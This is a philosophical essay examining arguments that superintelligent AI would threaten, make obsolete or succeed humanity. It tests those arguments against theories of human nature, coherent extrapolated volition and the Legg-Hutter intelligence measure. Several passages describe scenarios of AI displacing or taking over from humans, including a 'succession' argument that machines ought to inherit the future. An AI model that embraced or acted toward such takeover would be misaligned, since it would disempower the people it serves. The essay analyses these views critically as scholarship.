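# Conceptions of human nature in arguments about superintelligence and human obsolescence

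## The arguments, and six futures to test them on

Since the 1960s, writers on artificial intelligence have asked what would happen to human beings if machines became more intelligent than them. Some expect such machines to kill humanity or push it aside. Others expect people to survive in a world where machines could do everything better, and a smaller group holds that machines with better minds ought to take over from us. Each of these views combines a forecast about technology with a judgment of the outcome. That judgment depends on beliefs about what a human being is, what it takes to act and choose for oneself, and where value comes from. Philosophers disagreed about these questions long before computers existed, and people who argue about superintelligence often take a side without saying so.

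The mathematician Irving J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that outdoes humans in every intellectual activity and can therefore design still better machines. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) traces the idea from Good to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who prefers the word "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition compares the intellect's performance with that of humans but leaves open whether it feels anything and what it wants.

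Human obsolescence is the state in which human capacities no longer meet the standards or goals someone measures them against. A person can therefore be obsolete by one standard but not by another. The philosopher John Danaher has classified the varieties of human obsolescence.

The third term, existential risk, comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applies it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". That wording doesn't mention humans, but the next sentence describes humankind as a whole as being in peril, and the abstract of Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes a threat to "the entire future of humanity". The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, also defines the term by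 its consequences for humanity. The difference hardly matters as long as humans are the only candidates for Earth's intelligent life. But suppose that machines built on Earth outlive the last human and go on to do remarkable things. If those machines count as life, intelligent life from Earth has survived and may be fulfilling its potential, so the 2002 definition, read literally, implies that no existential disaster has occurred. If the term is defined by what happens to humanity, a disaster has occurred, unless "humanity" can include the machines.

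### Three arguments

The threat argument is the best known of the three. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the view behind it the extinction doctrine: humanity loses control of superintelligent AI and ends up extinct or permanently disempowered. Stripped down, it runs:

1. Machines will come to exceed humans greatly in virtually every cognitive domain.
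2. An intellect that superior, with goals that do not match ours, will displace human beings.
3. The displacement of human beings is a great loss.
4. So the arrival of such machines threatens a great loss.

Premises 1 and 2 are about capacities and their effects, but premise 3 is about worth, so evidence about relative intelligence can't establish it. Speakers rarely state premise 3 because hardly anyone would object to it. But "loss" could mean the deaths of billions of people, the end of a species, the end of all experience, or the end of human control over events. Someone who minds only the end of experience would not count it as a loss if machines that feel and enjoy things replaced humans.

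The obsolescence argument does not need anybody to die:

1. Machines will do everything that human beings do, and do it better.
2. What gives human beings a point is that they do things nothing else does as well.
3. So human beings will lose their point.

Here premise 2 is the step from capacity to worth, and it looks strange when written down. Most people have never been the best at anything, and they don't usually conclude that their lives lack a point. A person can also accept a strong version of premise 1 without drawing that conclusion. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", some of whose adherents expect humans to be almost completely replaced as producers of economic value but to remain as owners of capital and consumers. Their worries include unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation. These are serious, but a person can have all of them and still think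 that human life will have a point.

The succession argument turns the same forecast into good news:

1. Machines will have better minds than human beings have.
2. The future ought to belong to the best minds.
3. So human beings ought to let machines inherit it.

In premise 1, "better" means better at cognitive tasks, which tests can measure, but in premise 2 it has to mean better in some way that gives a mind a claim on the future. The conclusion follows only if the two senses are the same. In that case, premise 2 amounts to the view that skill at cognitive tasks confers a right to inherit the world. That view needs a defence, and its supporters do offer some. The same forecast, that machines will surpass us, leads to alarm in the first argument, a loss of purpose in the second and a welcome in the third, so something other than the forecast must separate them.

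### Whether people argue this way

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, provide some evidence that people do make these arguments, though hardly anyone numbers their premises in conversation. They used language models to extract the reasoning behind each guest's opinions on AI risk from 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews often run two or three hours. Two models worked on each guest's statements independently. A third compared their results, then kept the better one or wrote a corrected version. The output for each opinion was a "chain" consisting of a conclusion, its premises, and the links between them.

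The models sorted every premise into one of five types: a factual claim about the present or past, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition, or an evaluation. They also marked whether the speaker had stated the premise or left it implicit. A premise counted as implicit if it had to be added to what the speaker said for the conclusion to follow, assuming the speaker was trying to be coherent.

The revised version of the study, from September 2026, contains 2,597 chains. For the debate on existential risk, the models grouped chains that pass through the same causal steps. One group, titled "AI renders humans obsolete and becomes successor species", contains seven chains from six speakers. In these chains, the obsolescence argument leads directly to a forecast of succession. AI first matches or exceeds human cognition in broad domains. Humans then no longer contribute anything unique and necessary,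 and become "a biological bottleneck". AI takes over the dominant role on Earth, either because it can replicate and operate without humans or because it is simply the next stage of development. This group accounts for seven of the sixteen pessimistic chains on whether advanced AI will be humanity's protector or its successor. The threat argument is more common, with fourteen chains from twelve speakers in a group where misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity.

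These numbers are small, and Fridman's guests don't represent the public. About 88 per cent of them are men, and academics and technology executives dominate the discussion of AI risk. Truong and colleagues also grouped the chains by mechanism, not by how the speaker felt about the outcome. The seven chains therefore show that some guests reason this way, but not how many of the six speakers would lament the succession and how many merely expect it.

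Two other groups in the same catalogue draw different conclusions from the observation that machines can hibernate and repair themselves. In one, four speakers add that biological humans are fragile, and infer that machines can carry Earth-origin life and the human legacy into space even if biological humans die. In the other, two speakers infer that biological intelligence is a brief phase and that the long-term future belongs to machines. The models classed the first group's chains as optimistic and the second's as pessimistic. The speakers could agree on every fact about durability, and part of what separates them seems to be whether a machine counts as carrying on something of ours.

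In the first version of the study, more than 90 per cent of evaluative premises were implicit, compared with 42.5 per cent in the revised version. This large a difference for one podcast suggests that the share depends heavily on how the models extract the premises, so neither figure is a very reliable measurement. Even by the lower figure, speakers left many value judgments unspoken.

One case from the first version shows the problem more clearly than the percentages do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control a superintelligence, speaks of "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In the models' extraction, he defines it as humans losing meaning and purpose as AI surpasses all human capabilities and makes human contribution obsolete. The models then added a premise he had not stated, that losing meaning and purpose is bad.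 Few people would dispute that premise. The disputable claim is that being surpassed takes meaning away, but it is part of the definition, and the models did not list it as a separate premise. The same claim is explicit in another speaker's chain, about sexual devices replacing men: "A group whose primary functions are replicated becomes unnecessary." The chain does not specify what the group becomes unnecessary for, or to whom.

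Truong and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They paired optimists with pessimists on existential risk and traced each disagreement back to its roots. Only about 11 per cent of the roots were evaluative, compared with the nearly 17 per cent predicted from the share of evaluative premises in the chains of argument. Causal claims made up 40 per cent of the roots. Much of the public disagreement is therefore about whether people can control the machines, which no theory of human nature will settle. But the procedure identifies only disagreements, so it misses value judgments that both sides share. Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who dismisses the doom scenarios, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, so neither has to say exactly what would be lost. That question becomes pressing only in an argument with someone who does not mind humans being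 succeeded.

### Finding what an argument takes for granted

A presupposition here means a claim that an argument needs but does not state. One way to find it is to describe a future in enough detail that everyone is judging the same thing, then keep that description fixed and change only the account of what a human being is, or of what makes a human life go well. If the verdict on the future changes, the original verdict depended on the account. If the verdict stays the same, it did not depend on that particular account, although it may still depend on some other unstated claim.

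The hard part is keeping the description of each future fixed. People who dislike a future tend to add facts to it ("they would all be miserable really"), and then they are judging a different future. The method also cannot show that an account of human nature is true, only that a verdict depends on it.

Six futures serve as the test cases:

- *Extinction*: humans die out, and no minds follow them.
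- *Unconscious replacement*: capable machines take the place of humans. They build, calculate and explore, but they experience nothing.
- *Conscious replacement*: machines take the place of humans, and these machines have rich experience and projects of their own.
- *Comfortable dependence*: humans live long and well, but machines produce and decide everything of consequence.
- *Transformation*: humans change themselves step by step, by enhancement or by uploading (copying a mind onto a computer), until they are no longer *Homo sapiens*.
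- *Stasis*: nobody ever builds superintelligence, and humans stay much as they are.

None of the six futures involves a massacre. If machines killed everyone to replace us, nearly every moral theory would condemn the killing, which would make it hard to judge whether the replacement itself is bad. So in the first three futures humans dwindle peacefully, for example because people have fewer and fewer children.

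The differences between neighbouring cases matter more than the cases themselves. Extinction and unconscious replacement lead to very different events on Earth, but they don't differ in what anyone feels. Someone who thinks that all value lies in experience should therefore find them equally empty of value. Two of Fridman's guests reason roughly like this, holding that a world without consciousness may have no value. In conscious replacement there is experience, but there are no humans. Transformation may end with beings quite like the machines of conscious replacement, but an unbroken line leads from us to them, so anyone who judges the two cases differently must think that this continuity matters. Stasis is included because the absence of superintelligence need not be the neutral baseline that people tend to take it for. On Bostrom's definition, a permanent failure to develop could itself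 count as an existential disaster if it drastically curtailed what intelligent life from Earth might have become.

Comfortable dependence is a good case to try first because nobody is killed and nobody suffers much. A hedonist holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering, and so, when judging how a life goes, treats a human being as a subject of pleasant and unpleasant experience. People in comfortable dependence live long and well, so the hedonist would judge it favourably, and probably more favourably than the present. It does not matter to the hedonist that machines make the decisions. The hedonist could object that dependent people would grow bored or feel humiliated, but that changes the description, since bored and humiliated people are not living well in the hedonist's sense.

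Someone else might judge the same future by a different account of human nature, on which human beings form their own ends for reasons and shape their lives and societies by them. This report calls that capacity self-direction. People in comfortable dependence can presumably still choose their friends and hobbies, but they have no say over anything that matters to the course of their society. On this account, their lives lack something central to a good human life, and no amount of pleasure replaces it. A defender of self-direction might even prefer stasis, despite its diseases and drudgery, because people there still run their own affairs.

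The two judges agree on the facts of the case and reach different verdicts on comfortable dependence because they hold different accounts of the human. Two of Fridman's guests argue that AI will take over decision-making, that humans will thereby lose agency and power, and that this is an existential threat. The hedonist can accept the first two steps and reject the third. Yampolskiy, in the extraction by Truong and colleagues, fears that even surviving humans may live like animals in a zoo, "without agency or value", which seems to assume that losing agency means losing value. The defender of self-direction would more or less agree, but the hedonist thinks a contented animal in a well-kept zoo has lost nothing that counts. Amadori and colleagues put extinction and permanent disempowerment under one doctrine, which makes sense for forecasting because the same loss of control leads to both.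 But the hedonist has no reason to class a disempowerment this pleasant with extinction as an evil.

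## What "human nature" can mean

People who object to redesigning human beings often appeal to human nature, but so do people who support it. Weiss (2007), in *Humanity at the Turning Point*, quotes examples of both. Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, warned in 2002 that "human nature itself lies on the operating table". Gregory Stock, who favours altering the genes that parents pass on, wrote in the same year that refusing even to explore this would deny "our essential nature and perhaps our destiny". Kass means something we possess and could lose, while Stock means our ability to remake ourselves, which we would exercise by changing our genes.

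"Human nature" has at least four meanings in arguments about the human future. It can mean a fixed essence, a cluster of traits that evolution made common, a form of life that sets standards for those who live it, or an open nature that people complete through culture and choice. A change that would destroy human nature in one sense may leave it untouched in another.

### A fixed essence, and Hull's case against it

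On the essentialist account, human nature is a set of properties that are each necessary and together sufficient for being human. Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, gives the example of Descartes, who argued in 1637 that language sets us apart from animals and machines. Descartes could imagine a machine that utters words, but not one that gives a sensible answer to whatever anyone says to it, as "the dullest of men can do". The language models that Truong and colleagues used to extract podcast guests' reasoning come close enough to doing this that language alone no longer seems a reliable way to tell humans from machines. An essentialist who agreed with Descartes would now have to count some machines as human or add another property to the list.

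The philosopher of biology David Hull raised a deeper problem in his article *On Human Nature* (1986). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If humans have an essence, then some trait or set of traits belongs to all humans and only to humans, and having it is what makes them human.
2. Members of a species vary, because mutation and sexual recombination keep producing new variants. It is therefore unlikely that all humans share any given trait. Some people have no legs and some never acquire language, and they are human all the same.
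3. Species also resemble one another, because they inherit genes from common ancestors or evolve similar traits separately. A trait that nearly all humans share will probably turn up elsewhere.
4. Now and then a trait may be both universal in a species and unique to it. Such cases are rare, temporary and accidental, and an animal born without the trait would still belong to the species.
5. So no such trait makes anyone human, and humans have no essence.

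The end of step 4 depends on a view about what makes an animal a member of its species. Most evolutionary biologists think it is descent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* illustrates this by comparing species with chemical elements. Any atom with seven protons is nitrogen, wherever it came from, and nitrogen could appear in a universe that had never contained any, whereas a species can exist only if it or a parent species existed just before. A perfect copy of a human being with no human ancestors would therefore not belong to *Homo sapiens*, but Hull suggested that a synthetic organism might belong if it had children with ordinary humans.

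An essentialist could answer that biology doesn't determine what "human" means in ethics. Kant was interested in human beings mainly as examples of rational beings, and Hull's argument does not apply to the claim that rational beings have an essence. But this answer gives up the idea that only humans have that essence. Rational aliens would have it too, and so would artificial agents that acted for reasons. The answer also leaves out humans who cannot reason.

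Hull also had a moral worry. People have insisted that we are all essentially the same partly because they want a foundation for human rights, and he asked why rights should depend on such sameness. If they do, step 5 is alarming. But it isn't obvious that they do, since nobody has to check that a person has some essential trait before objecting to that person being tortured.

### Traits that evolution made common

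Machery accepts Hull's argument against essences but thinks a more modest notion of human nature survives it. On his "nomological" account, human nature consists of the traits that most humans have because of how the species evolved, such as walking on two legs, the capacity to speak and a fearful reaction to sudden noise. These traits need not be unique to humans or universal among them. Many animals also fear sudden noise, and people with damage to a part of the brain called the amygdala may lack that fear. Variation among humans is no objection to the account because it defines who is human by descent, not by these traits.

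Machery counts a common trait as part of human nature only if the trait itself has an evolutionary history. Human shame qualifies if it is a modified version of an emotion that our common ancestors with the great apes had. The belief that water is wet doesn't qualify, though nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it by touching water. Machery concedes that evolution plays some part in this belief, since it gave us the sense of touch. Other philosophers doubt that anyone can clearly separate evolved traits from learned ones, because people have always reshaped their surroundings and learned from them.

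Machery anticipates the objection that this notion isn't really one of human nature, because it doesn't define humans, set them apart, or describe what a normal human is like. He replies that it still serves some of the same purposes as older notions. Saying that bias against outsiders belongs to human nature is a substantial claim that could be false, because it means that the bias is widespread and that culture alone doesn't explain it.

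But on this account, human nature no longer provides guidance. Machery writes that there is "nothing wrong" in lacking the properties that make up human nature, and he allows that it can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the example of dark skin, which stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago, if that is when skin colour began to vary. The mind has changed too. Anatomically modern humans appeared an estimated 150,000 years ago, but symbols, complex tools and coordinated hunting may have become widespread only about 50,000 years ago. Much of what we now consider typically human psychology may therefore have been missing for two thirds of the history of the species.

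### A form of life that sets standards

Aristotle's account does offer guidance. He argued that a good thing of any kind is one that performs its characteristic function well, as a good eye sees well. He thought the characteristic function of human beings is to exercise reason or live by it. A good human being is therefore one whose life centres on reasoning well.

Aristotle's claim about reason describes a fully developed human life, and a person can fall short of that without ceasing to be human. Scholars now largely agree that he was not trying to define the species by a single trait. His list of distinguishing marks includes blinking and having hair on both eyelids.

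Evolutionary biology doesn't include the idea of a "fully developed form" either, since it treats variation as normal and doesn't rank the variants. Modern followers of Aristotle have several replies. Philippa Foot held that moral judgments are the same sort of judgment as calling a plant or animal a healthy or defective member of its kind. Her ally Rosalind Hursthouse points out that zoologists and botanists routinely make such judgments, whatever evolutionary theorists say about species. She also limits the claim to humans as they are now, as they have been for a few thousand years, and as they will be for perhaps not much longer.

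Michael Thompson starts from how we describe living things. "The domestic cat has four legs" remains true when a cat loses one. The sentence describes a form of life rather than giving a statistic about cats, and we can use it to judge that the three-legged cat lacks something. Thompson thinks we have a similar concept of the human form of life, that we rely on it whenever we understand ourselves as eating, breathing or feeling pain, and that no discovery about evolution could therefore overturn it. But people also find it natural to attribute fixed essences to races and sexes, so the ease of thinking this way is poor evidence that it is correct.

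Martha Nussbaum drops the appeal to biology. She holds that we decide through ethical reflection which capacities are central to a human life, and her list includes bodily needs, play, humour and practical reason. She sets three thresholds, for living a human life at all, a fully human one and a good one. Having human parents is not enough to meet even the lowest. Hull's objection doesn't apply to her account, but because she derives the account from values, it can't independently support those values. Critics have also objected that a norm for the species slights people who live by other standards, such as members of Deaf communities.

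### A nature that people make for themselves

Jean-Paul Sartre denied that there is a human nature to live up to. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946), he argued that people first exist and only afterwards become something definite, through their choices. In his view, unlike a paper knife, we have no purpose set in advance, because nobody designed us.

German writers on philosophical anthropology, a tradition that asks what kind of creature a human being is, reached a related view from biology. Arnold Gehlen described humans as deficient animals. We have no fur, claws or reliable instincts to fit us to a particular environment, so we have to act, make tools and build institutions to survive. The zoologist Adolf Portmann supplied some of the evidence. A human newborn's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size and keeps growing at the fetal rate for a year, while the baby's eyes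 and ears are already working. Much of the brain's development therefore happens around other people, in what Portmann called a "social uterus".

Michael Landmann, the philosopher Weiss draws on, built his account of human beings around creativity and dependence on culture. We are born unfinished and a culture completes us, but people made that culture and can change it. Landmann thought Sartre had exaggerated how freely people choose, because they always choose from within a culture. In his view, even the greatest genius takes more from a culture than they add to it.

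Landmann calls a timeless core of man an illusion, yet he describes creativity and dependence on culture as timeless structures of human existence. Weiss doesn't fully resolve this tension. Landmann can say that only the structure is fixed and that its content stays open. But if the structure rests on features of our infancy, it is a product of evolution, and our descendants could lose it.

### Whether one concept can do all the work

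Each of these accounts does something that the others do badly. Descent determines who belongs to the species but explains almost nothing about what people are like. Machery's traits describe people but provide no standards for how to live. Aristotle's followers offer such standards, but their account fits uneasily with biology.

Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer (2014), in *Recent Work on Human Nature*, sort the reactions to this predicament into three groups. Some philosophers defend essences in the old sense, some would drop the concept of human nature, and others revise it. Kronfeldner's later book, *What's Left of Human Nature?* (2018), revises the concept by splitting it up. She argues that no single thing can serve to say who is human, describe what humans are like and explain why they are like that. She also stresses how often people have used talk of human nature to treat some humans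 as less than human. Löffler, in *The Plasticities of Human Nature*, gives a mild example of the confusion that makes this possible: people once called votes for women "unnatural" when they were merely unfamiliar.

Lewens (2012), in *Human nature*, goes further and accepts only a very permissive notion as biologically respectable, one that covers the reliable dispositions of the species as a whole. In that sense people have altered human nature many times already, and the concept offers no guidance about whether to alter it again. He recommends not mentioning human nature at all in debates about enhancement, because the Aristotelian picture is so tempting. Ramsey (2012), in *How human nature can inform human enhancement*, agrees with Lewens's criticisms of Machery but not with this advice. Ramsey defines human nature as the way traits cluster over the course of human lives, and argues that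 knowing these patterns can inform decisions about enhancement.

Both may be right, since they are talking about different kinds of help. If raising one capacity tends to lower another later in life, anyone planning to raise it should want to know, but that doesn't show that the existing pattern deserves protection. I think Lewens's warning has more force for arguments about superintelligence, because the usual mistake there is to assume that changing what humans are like would be a loss.

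### From a changed nature to a loss

Heilinger (2014), in *Anthropological Arguments in the Ethical Debate about Human Enhancement*, sets out the form of anthropological arguments: we should not do something because it would alter a certain human trait, and that trait is valuable for some further reason. The argument depends on that further reason. If the reason is only that the trait belongs to human nature, the argument needs the premise that whatever belongs to human nature is worth keeping.

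Francis Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) shows how hard it is to supply something better. He defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of our species because of genes rather than environment, which is close to Machery's definition. But he also wants human nature to ground equal rights, and a list of typical traits can't do that. So he introduces "Factor X", the quality that remains when we strip away everything accidental about a person, such as looks, class and talent, and that entitles everyone to the same minimum of respect. He argues that Factor X is reason, language, emotion and moral choice combined in a whole human being, not any one of them alone, and he fears that tampering with one part could damage the whole.

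I doubt that Fukuyama's Factor X can both be the basis of human equality and be something that editing our traits could take away. If it consists of traits that a person must actually have, then infants and people with severe brain damage lack some of them, and it can't support the equality he wanted to protect. He could say instead that everyone born human has it, whatever their traits. That would protect equality, but it would be unclear how editing a trait could take Factor X away from anyone.

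The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued against the premise that what belongs to human nature is worth keeping. In *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009), he pointed out that human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, so altering it is not in itself a loss. If a safe treatment weakened everyone's bias against outsiders, which is Machery's example, human nature in Machery's sense would have changed, but it is hard to see that change in itself as a loss.

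Fukuyama has a reply in his 2004 essay on transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. He argued that our good traits are bound up with our bad ones, and that people without any feeling of exclusivity would not be loyal to those close to them either. He may well be right, and if so, the treatment could do real harm. But the harm would be the loss of loyalty, which we value for reasons unrelated to its being natural. His reply is therefore a reason to be cautious about side effects, but it does not refute Buchanan's main point.

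Kass asks how anyone will know what counts as an improvement if we can no longer look to an unalterable human nature for a standard. Part of the answer is that we already judge some natural traits to be bad, so we must have other standards. But Kass has a point about extreme cases. Our ideas of friendship and courage developed among creatures who can be lonely and can die. Beings who could neither be lonely nor die might judge their own lives by standards that mean little to us, and we might be unable to say whether they had gained or lost by the change.

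In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas objects to parents choosing some of a child's genes to give it certain qualities, whatever the value of those qualities. The child may be unable to see itself as the sole author of its own life, because somebody else's intentions are built into its body. All parents impose intentions on their children through upbringing, but a growing child can argue with its upbringing and reject it, which it can't do with its genome. Habermas thinks this creates a lasting inequality between designer and designed, and he worries about a society in which people no longer regard each other as equals by birth.

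Habermas's objection applies even to good traits, since they would still come from someone else's plan, so pointing to bad natural traits doesn't answer it. A better reply is that no one chooses their own genes anyway, and a random draw is not obviously more one's own than a considered choice. Habermas has to hold that another person's intention makes the difference. This is plausible when parents design a child to fulfil their own ambition, but less so when they remove a painful disease, which he would permit because the child could be presumed to agree. His objection also has little force against adults who alter only themselves.

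Löffler starts from Aristotle but reaches a position close to Buchanan's. He thinks the serious problems with such interventions are risk and fairness, and he does not think the genome is strictly off limits. Heilinger tries to keep a moral role for human nature by letting everyone affected deliberate together about which traits matter. He expects them to agree on so little that the result would permit most enhancements.

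### What humanity would want

In AI safety, the most ambitious use of human nature is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, published in 2004. He wanted a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence. Programmers who wrote down their own values would probably get them wrong, and would impose them on everyone else. So he suggested that the machine work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that.

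Under this procedure, the machine first estimates what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It then acts where these idealised wishes agree strongly enough and holds back where they conflict. Yudkowsky wanted disagreement to block an action more easily than agreement could bring one about. The procedure uses human nature as it is now only as a starting point, because people who are biased against outsiders may wish that they weren't.

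But the machine will have little to act on unless people's idealised wishes agree on a good deal. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that human minds are alike underneath, which he took from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Their *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) starts from the fact that a complex adaptation, such as an eye or a similarly intricate mental mechanism, needs many genes. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, which people inherit independently. If half the population has each gene, only one person in 1,024 has all ten. If 99 per cent have each gene, about 90 per cent have all ten. Complex adaptations can therefore persist only if nearly everyone has the genes for them, and people's genetic differences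 should mostly be in simpler things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several objections. Selection need not produce the same structures in every member of a group, and human psychology has presumably kept evolving since the Stone Age. A bigger problem for Yudkowsky's purpose is that people can have the same capacities without having the same thoughts and wishes, just as people everywhere have the capacity for language but speak thousands of languages. It is plausible that nearly all humans can perceive, desire and feel emotions, but much less clear that evolution made them desire the same particular things.

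Besides shared machinery, the proposal therefore needs knowledge, reflection and a longer common upbringing to bring people's wishes together. Landmann gives a reason to doubt that they would. If culture helps to make people what they are, nobody can remove it to find what they really want underneath. Imagining that everyone had grown up together means imagining a particular shared culture. Different cultures might lead to different wishes, and the machine would have to choose one before it could work out what people would want.

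The hedonist and the defender of self-direction disagreed about comfortable dependence although they had the same facts. If further knowledge and reflection would change neither of their minds, and humanity is full of people like both, a machine that follows its rule will neither bring about comfortable dependence nor prevent it. The machine might still prevent plagues and asteroid strikes, which almost nobody wants. That would achieve a great deal, but it would leave most disputes about the human future open. A machine able to prevent plagues also influences the future when it does not act.

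The designers could require only a large majority to agree. The procedure then becomes a kind of voting by idealised people, and the minority will ask why it should accept the result. The designers can't appeal to what all humans want deep down, because the minority doesn't want it. Alternatively, the machine could idealise people further, until they all agree. With enough added knowledge and changes to their character, perhaps anyone would agree with anyone, but these idealised versions might be so unlike us that we have little reason to treat their wishes as ours.

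Weak unity would turn a question that Yudkowsky hoped to answer by studying human minds into a political question about how to act when people permanently disagree. It would not in itself make the proposal useless or dangerous. Yudkowsky also starts from human minds because values worth having may depend on their fine details, which could be true even if people differ a lot.

### Transformation and stasis

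Transformation is gradual, but an essentialist has to say that the last human disappears at some step, however small. That step depends on what the essence is. If it is reason, an uploaded mind that still reasons may have kept everything essential, but if it includes having a living human body, uploading ends humanity at once. (Whether the uploaded mind is the same person as before is a further question.) Stasis preserves the essence in either case, but this makes it the better future only if the essence is valuable, which requires a separate argument.

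Others define humans by descent. On this view, children with edited genes are human as long as they belong to the same network of ancestry and reproduction, even if they look and think very differently from us. An upload is not human because it has no place in that network, however closely it resembles the person it was copied from.

If engineers gave everyone a much better memory, the trait would be common, but on Machery's account it wouldn't be part of human nature, because it would come from engineering and not from the evolution of the species. As transformation replaced more inherited traits, people would have less human nature in his sense, and there would be nothing wrong with that. Stasis would keep the inherited traits for the time being, including the bias against outsiders, but that doesn't count in its favor.

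An Aristotelian will ask how well the changed people live, and by which standard. Descendants who feel no need for friends are badly off by the standard of the human form of life, as a wolf that ignores its pack is by the standard of wolves, but they may be flourishing if they have a form of life of their own. Nobody has given a rule for when the old standard stops applying, and in a gradual transformation both standards would seem to apply to many generations. Stasis avoids this problem, but an Aristotelian has no reason to be complacent about it, because the human standard still applies and people who are ill, ignorant or worn out by drudgery fall short of it.

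If human nature is open, neither transformation nor stasis in itself departs from it. Stock would see transformation as its fullest expression. Landmann would probably be more careful, because people who remake themselves still need a culture from which to learn what is worth becoming, and a list of possible upgrades doesn't provide one. Some transformations would also end human nature's openness, for instance if one generation engineered its descendants to be content with whatever they had. A world without superintelligence can go on changing its laws, religions and ways of life indefinitely, and Landmann would object to it only if people tried to stop those from changing too. He thought that people learn from their mistakes, so political systems that halt history for fear of how people will use their freedom cripple them.

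## Intelligence as the measure of a human being

Reason is one of the oldest candidates for a human essence, and the one superintelligence seems to threaten most directly. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence needs a scale that covers both humans and machines. IQ does not provide one, because a score only shows how someone did relative to other people, with 100 as the average. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, thought IQ unsuitable for machines, some of which might outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

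Even if machines scored far above us on a good scale of intelligence, we would be inferior to them in a broader sense only if intelligence is what gives human beings their standing. Hardly anyone believes this when comparing people with each other. A surgeon doesn't matter more than her patient just because she would do better on a reasoning test. Someone who does base standing on intelligence could avoid ranking people by saying that standing requires only a certain amount, which nearly everyone has, and that having more makes no difference. But then a machine with a thousand times as much wouldn't outrank us either. If extra intelligence does raise a being's standing, superintelligent machines would outrank us, but people would already be unequal in standing.

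Human worth doesn't depend on our being the most intelligent species, though believing that it does would explain why superintelligence feels like a demotion. Suppose far more intelligent beings have lived in another galaxy for a billion years. Then we were never the most intelligent, and learning this would hurt our pride without making anyone's life on Earth matter less. Likewise, a machine built here couldn't lower our worth merely by being more intelligent, although it could harm us in ways that distant aliens can't.

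### One scale for people and machines

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to humans, dogs, flies and robots alike. They start by defining it informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, after each action the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward works like a treat in dog training, so the agent doesn't need to understand instructions. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. A good player guesses one, but switches if the coins turn out to be heavily biased.

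The agent's result in one environment is the total reward it can expect there, which they cap at 1. To get a single score they have to combine the results from infinitely many environments, so they can't weight them all equally. They give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The "correct" continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58. The full measure is:

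Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π, and the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

Suppose only two environments exist. Agent A earns 0.4 in the first and 1.0 in the second, while agent B earns 0.7 and 0.2. If the first environment has K = 1 and the second has K = 3, their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. A then scores 0.4/2 + 1.0/8 = 0.325, and B scores 0.7/2 + 0.2/8 = 0.375, so B is the more intelligent agent. If the two complexities are swapped, A leads by 0.55 to 0.1875, although neither agent has changed. Lowering the second environment's complexity by a single bit, from K = 3 to K = 2, also reverses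 the original ranking, and A leads by 0.45 to 0.40.

K also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program. A job that takes one line in one programming language may take fifty in another, and the length of an environment's description can vary in the same way. Any such computer can imitate any other using a translating program, so changing the machine adds at most the length of that program to K. Legg and Hutter were not very worried about this because they expected that length to be small for reasonable machines, but adding ten bits to K divides an environment's weight by 1,024.

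Hutter later helped show how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the score. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any strategy a computer could follow, there is a reference machine on which that strategy scores almost as high as possible. They imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the strategy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. Even an agent that does nothing can then score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but they had no general test for a natural one and concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

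Others object to favouring simple environments at all. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

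Without weights, we could call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is more intelligent than any other by this test. If two agents behave differently, there is a first point at which they choose different actions. One possible environment gives full reward forever after the first agent's choice and nothing after the second's, and another does the reverse, so neither agent does at least as well as the other in every environment.

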